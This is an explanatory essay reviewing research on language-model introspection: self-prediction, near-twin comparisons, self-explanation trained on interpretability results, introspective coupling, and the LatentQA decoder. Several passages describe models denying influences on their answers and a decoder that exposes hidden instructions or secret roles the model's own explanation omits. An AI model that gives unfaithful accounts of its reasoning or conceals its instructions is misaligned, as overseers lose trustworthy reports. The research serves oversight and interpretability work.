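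A model that could simulate itself might therefore predict that it would answer yes to the museum question but be unable to explain why. It could learn more by simulating its answer to a changed prompt. If it correctly predicted that it would answer no when the prompt left out the tourist district, that would be evidence that the district affected its original answer.

### One reply or the whole distribution

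To break down its 59%, the museum model would need information about more than its most likely answer. Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models' predictions also reflected their less likely replies. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of its hypothetical reply, it should predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

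The researchers sampled 20 replies to each prompt at temperature 1 and compared the predicted distribution of answers with the actual one. For Llama 3.1 70B, on questions about the second letter of an animal's name, the average error was 23.0 before training. It fell to 8.7 after Llama was trained to predict itself, while an outside model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only Llama's most likely replies, so they could not have taught it how often it gave other replies. Llama's results were weaker for other properties.

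In the LessWrong thread, a commenter proposed asking a model for its three most likely answers and their probabilities. A researcher pointed to the results on animals. The commenter found them somewhat persuasive but saw a difference between matching a distribution over many attempts and describing it in one. Suppose a program returns random whole numbers, and someone wants to know how often each last digit occurs. They can run it many times and record the last digit each time without knowing anything about how it works, but to state the frequencies without running it, they would have to know something about the program.

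By this argument, the museum model could predict "yes" in 59% of its attempts and "no" in the rest, and no single prediction would contain the number 59. The researcher replied that training a model to state a distribution in words should work. The SelfReflect experiments give some reason to doubt this, because training a model on good summaries did not help it summarize its answers to new questions.

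Stating the distribution would also be a stronger result under the definition based on the amount of computation. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the original question and read off the second letter, which takes no more computation than asking for a prediction. But estimating the museum's 59% by sampling takes hundreds of replies. A model that reliably stated this figure in one reply would save much of that computation, unless people could read the figure directly from its token probabilities.

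### A comparison between near-twins

An outside model may do worse simply because it is a different kind of model. A commenter in the thread pointed out that two linear regressions fitted to different halves of a dataset might match each other more closely than either matches a logistic regression, even though linear regression involves no introspection.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) dealt with this problem by including very similar models. Some of the 21 open-weight models differed only in the random seed used for training. If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model.

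One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the sentences themselves:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, the researchers asked the model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. They averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel any preference for the first option. Then, for every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated how well A's answers correlated with B's sentence probabilities.

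The models' answers and their sentence probabilities both usually favored the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed on individual pairs. Across 294 pairs on which models differed, a model's answers correlated more strongly with the sentence probabilities of similar models, but no more strongly with its own than with those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting words.

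The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting themselves before training. The questions also differed. Whether a sentence is good English is a question about English, and a model can answer it correctly without reporting the probability it would give the sentence.

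The results change how we should read the self-prediction advantage, because GPT-4o and Llama are much less alike than near-twins. If a model predicts itself by simulating its own reply, a near-twin could simulate its own reply to the same prompt and would often get the same result. *Looking Inward* doesn't show that the original model would still have an advantage over a near-twin.

### Training on interpretability results

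Predicting a reply doesn't require describing the calculation behind it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to train models to do the latter. The difficulty is finding correct descriptions to train on. They obtained these from interpretability methods, which examine or change a network's internals, and used them to train models on three kinds of question:

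- What does a feature respond to? If a pattern of activations appears on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". An automated method searches for the description that best predicts where the pattern appears.
- What happens if someone changes an activation? A model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for example to "Italy". This is activation patching.
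- What happens if someone removes part of the prompt? The researchers delete a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question and record whether the answer changes, and to what.

The researchers then trained copies of the model, and other models, to give these answers in words. For questions about activations, they inserted the relevant activations into the explaining model's input as if they were an extra token.

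The table shows how well different models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score measures how closely their descriptions agreed with reference descriptions of features that were not in the training data. The second comes from a harder test, in which the models described all of the activations at one point in the network. It measures how well their descriptions predicted where similar activations would appear. A perfect score on either is 100.

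| Model that wrote the descriptions | Single features | All activations at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the assistant version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its input aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

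The small Llama described its own activations much better than the far larger one did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. With only 0.8% of the training data, the small model had already reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

But its close relatives did about as well on single features, and the earlier version also matched it on the harder test. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are, which agrees with the results on grammar. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its activations have a different size, so the researchers had to add a layer to translate from one model to the other. Training this layer in advance to align the two models' activations raised the second score from 12.6 to 33.8, so some of the outsider's difficulty came from reading an unfamiliar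 format.

The hint-removal experiment avoids the problem of format because the explaining model sees only text. Qwen3 8B described its own behaviour exactly right in 83.4% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts about Qwen, described Qwen's behaviour exactly right in 58.1%. On activation patching, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Llama was neither larger than Qwen nor closely related to it, so these comparisons don't show how well a stronger or more closely related model would have done.

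Without training, Qwen was exactly right about the hint in only 8.9% of cases. It predicted in just 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, even though the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint mattered in about half of them. Training corrected most of these errors, which suggests that models can learn to report some influences they would otherwise deny.

The three kinds of question also limit what the models learned to describe. In the first two, the researchers chose the activation, so the model didn't have to find the important one itself. In the museum example, a trained model might correctly report that one feature responds to tourism and that deleting the district would change its answer to no. It would not have learned to explain how tourism, Mondays and school holidays combine to produce 59%, because no training example asked for this. The reference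 descriptions used in training were also imperfect. On one measure, Llama's own descriptions scored slightly higher.

Li and colleagues kept the model they wanted to explain fixed and trained a copy of it to write the explanations. Training changes the copy's behaviour, so the copy no longer matches the model it describes. They accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but consider it more useful to explain the original.

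### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A copy that has learned to describe the original model might describe the original's behaviour or its own. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish these cases.

In the museum example, suppose the original model answers yes when the visitor mentions that their brother thinks the museum is open, and no without this remark. The correct explanation is that removing the remark would change the answer to no. The researchers train a copy on many explanations like this one. During training the copy's behaviour drifts, and it now answers yes with or without the remark. If the copy has only memorized the original's behaviour, its explanation will still be that removing the remark would change its answer, but if it describes its own behaviour, its explanation will be that the answer would stay the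 same, contrary to its training data.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on three tasks, each with a different influence: a hint in a multiple-choice question, the framing of a moral dilemma in the first or third person, and the user's stated role in a request the model might refuse. To limit the drift, they added a penalty for behaving differently from the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}\right)$$

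The first term trains the explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the copy's behaviour had drifted enough to change the correct explanation, the copy's explanations matched its own behaviour rather than the original's 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral dilemmas and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the copy described the original better than itself.

This may seem backwards, since the penalty keeps the copy closer to the original. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to connect its explanations with its behaviour only if the two agree often enough during training. If its behaviour drifts too far, the training explanations no longer describe it correctly, and it can only memorize them. In an experiment with continually updated explanations, the connection appeared when at least 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour, and disappeared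 at 60% or less. The results of their test with different learning rates did not fit this account, so other factors probably matter too.

The researchers replaced Qwen's explanations with ones that described Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two sets agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described Llama.

To look for the connection inside the network, Guo and colleagues transferred activations between prompts at many points and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This is evidence that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to produce its answer and to report on it. It is consistent with self-simulation, in which a model would work out its answer with and without the hint and report any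 difference.

The researchers also trained new behaviour into the model while it was learning to explain itself. They wrote multiple-choice questions in nonsense language, so that the model could not know the answers from elsewhere, and trained it on answers without explanations. The model then correctly described how a hint affected its answers to these questions in 90.5% of cases, while a version that had never seen the questions did no better than chance. This shows that the explanations reflected the new training, but it isn't a full test of privileged access, because the other version had not seen the training answers. A fairer comparison would have used another model that had seen them.

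Developers could then keep training a model without rewriting its explanations each time its behaviour changed. In further experiments, the explanations also followed changes caused by training on ordinary chat data and on warm, empathetic replies that make a model more likely to agree with users. But each model learned to describe only one kind of influence, and the question always named that influence. Someone could ask a museum model trained this way whether the brother's remark mattered, but nothing in the training would lead the model to mention the remark without being asked.

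### A decoder for activations

One model can describe an answer that another model gave. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a separate decoder to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of that model.

To create training data, the researchers gave the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary question. For example, they told it to imagine being a pirate, then asked about the colour of the sky. They recorded the activations from a middle layer and inserted them into the first layer of the decoder, which then had to answer a question about the assistant. In the pirate example, the question could be how the assistant would speak, and the correct answer was "Like a pirate". They used 16,732 examples of instructions, goals and personas, with questions and answers written by another language model.

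The decoder could have read the word "pirate" directly from the activations at that word. To prevent this, in some examples the researchers removed the activations for the instruction and kept only those for the question about the sky. These still carry information about the pirate, because the model's attention mechanism passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In the main test of reading, the target model secretly played a famous person. The decoder had to identify the role from activations over the user's messages alone, while GPT-4 used the conversation, including the replies. When all 25 possible roles were scientists, the decoder was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4. With an easier list that included fictional characters and politicians, its lead was only 2.7 points. In one conversation, the model's replies hinted at a codebreaker, which would fit both Alan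 Turing and Claude Shannon. The decoder's output was more specific and pointed to Shannon, the correct answer.

The decoder had access to the target model's activations and GPT-4 didn't, so this comparison doesn't test privileged access. It does show that the activations contained facts about the coming reply that were hard to infer from the text, and that a trained network could put them into words. Researchers could also specify a description, such as a goal of promoting vegan food, and use the decoder to adjust the target model until its activations fitted that description. The model then behaved accordingly, so the decoder had picked out something that affects behaviour.

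In the museum example, a decoder might reveal a hidden instruction to sound optimistic about opening hours, which the model's own explanation might leave out. But the decoder's training answers describe instructions and styles of reply, and nobody checked them against individual steps of a calculation. If someone asked the decoder whether the model had assumed a daily schedule, it could give a plausible answer based on general information about museums. Pan and colleagues would need training data with known assumptions to test whether such answers are reliable.

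### Explaining a reply that has already happened

In most of these experiments, researchers ask what a model would do, while the museum visitor wants to know why the model has just answered yes. In the LessWrong thread, one of the researchers behind *Looking Inward* argued that a model can't normally look back at why it gave an answer because, by default, the internal state behind one token is lost by the time the model writes the next, and only the text remains.

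That seems too strong, since the LatentQA decoder relies on information that attention has carried forward from earlier tokens. The museum model might still hold some trace of an assumed schedule after it has answered. But its explanation would have to draw on that trace, and a model that explains itself by simulation would answer the question again instead. If the original reply was one of the 41% that were "no", a new simulation would be more likely to produce a "yes", along with reasons for an answer the model never gave.
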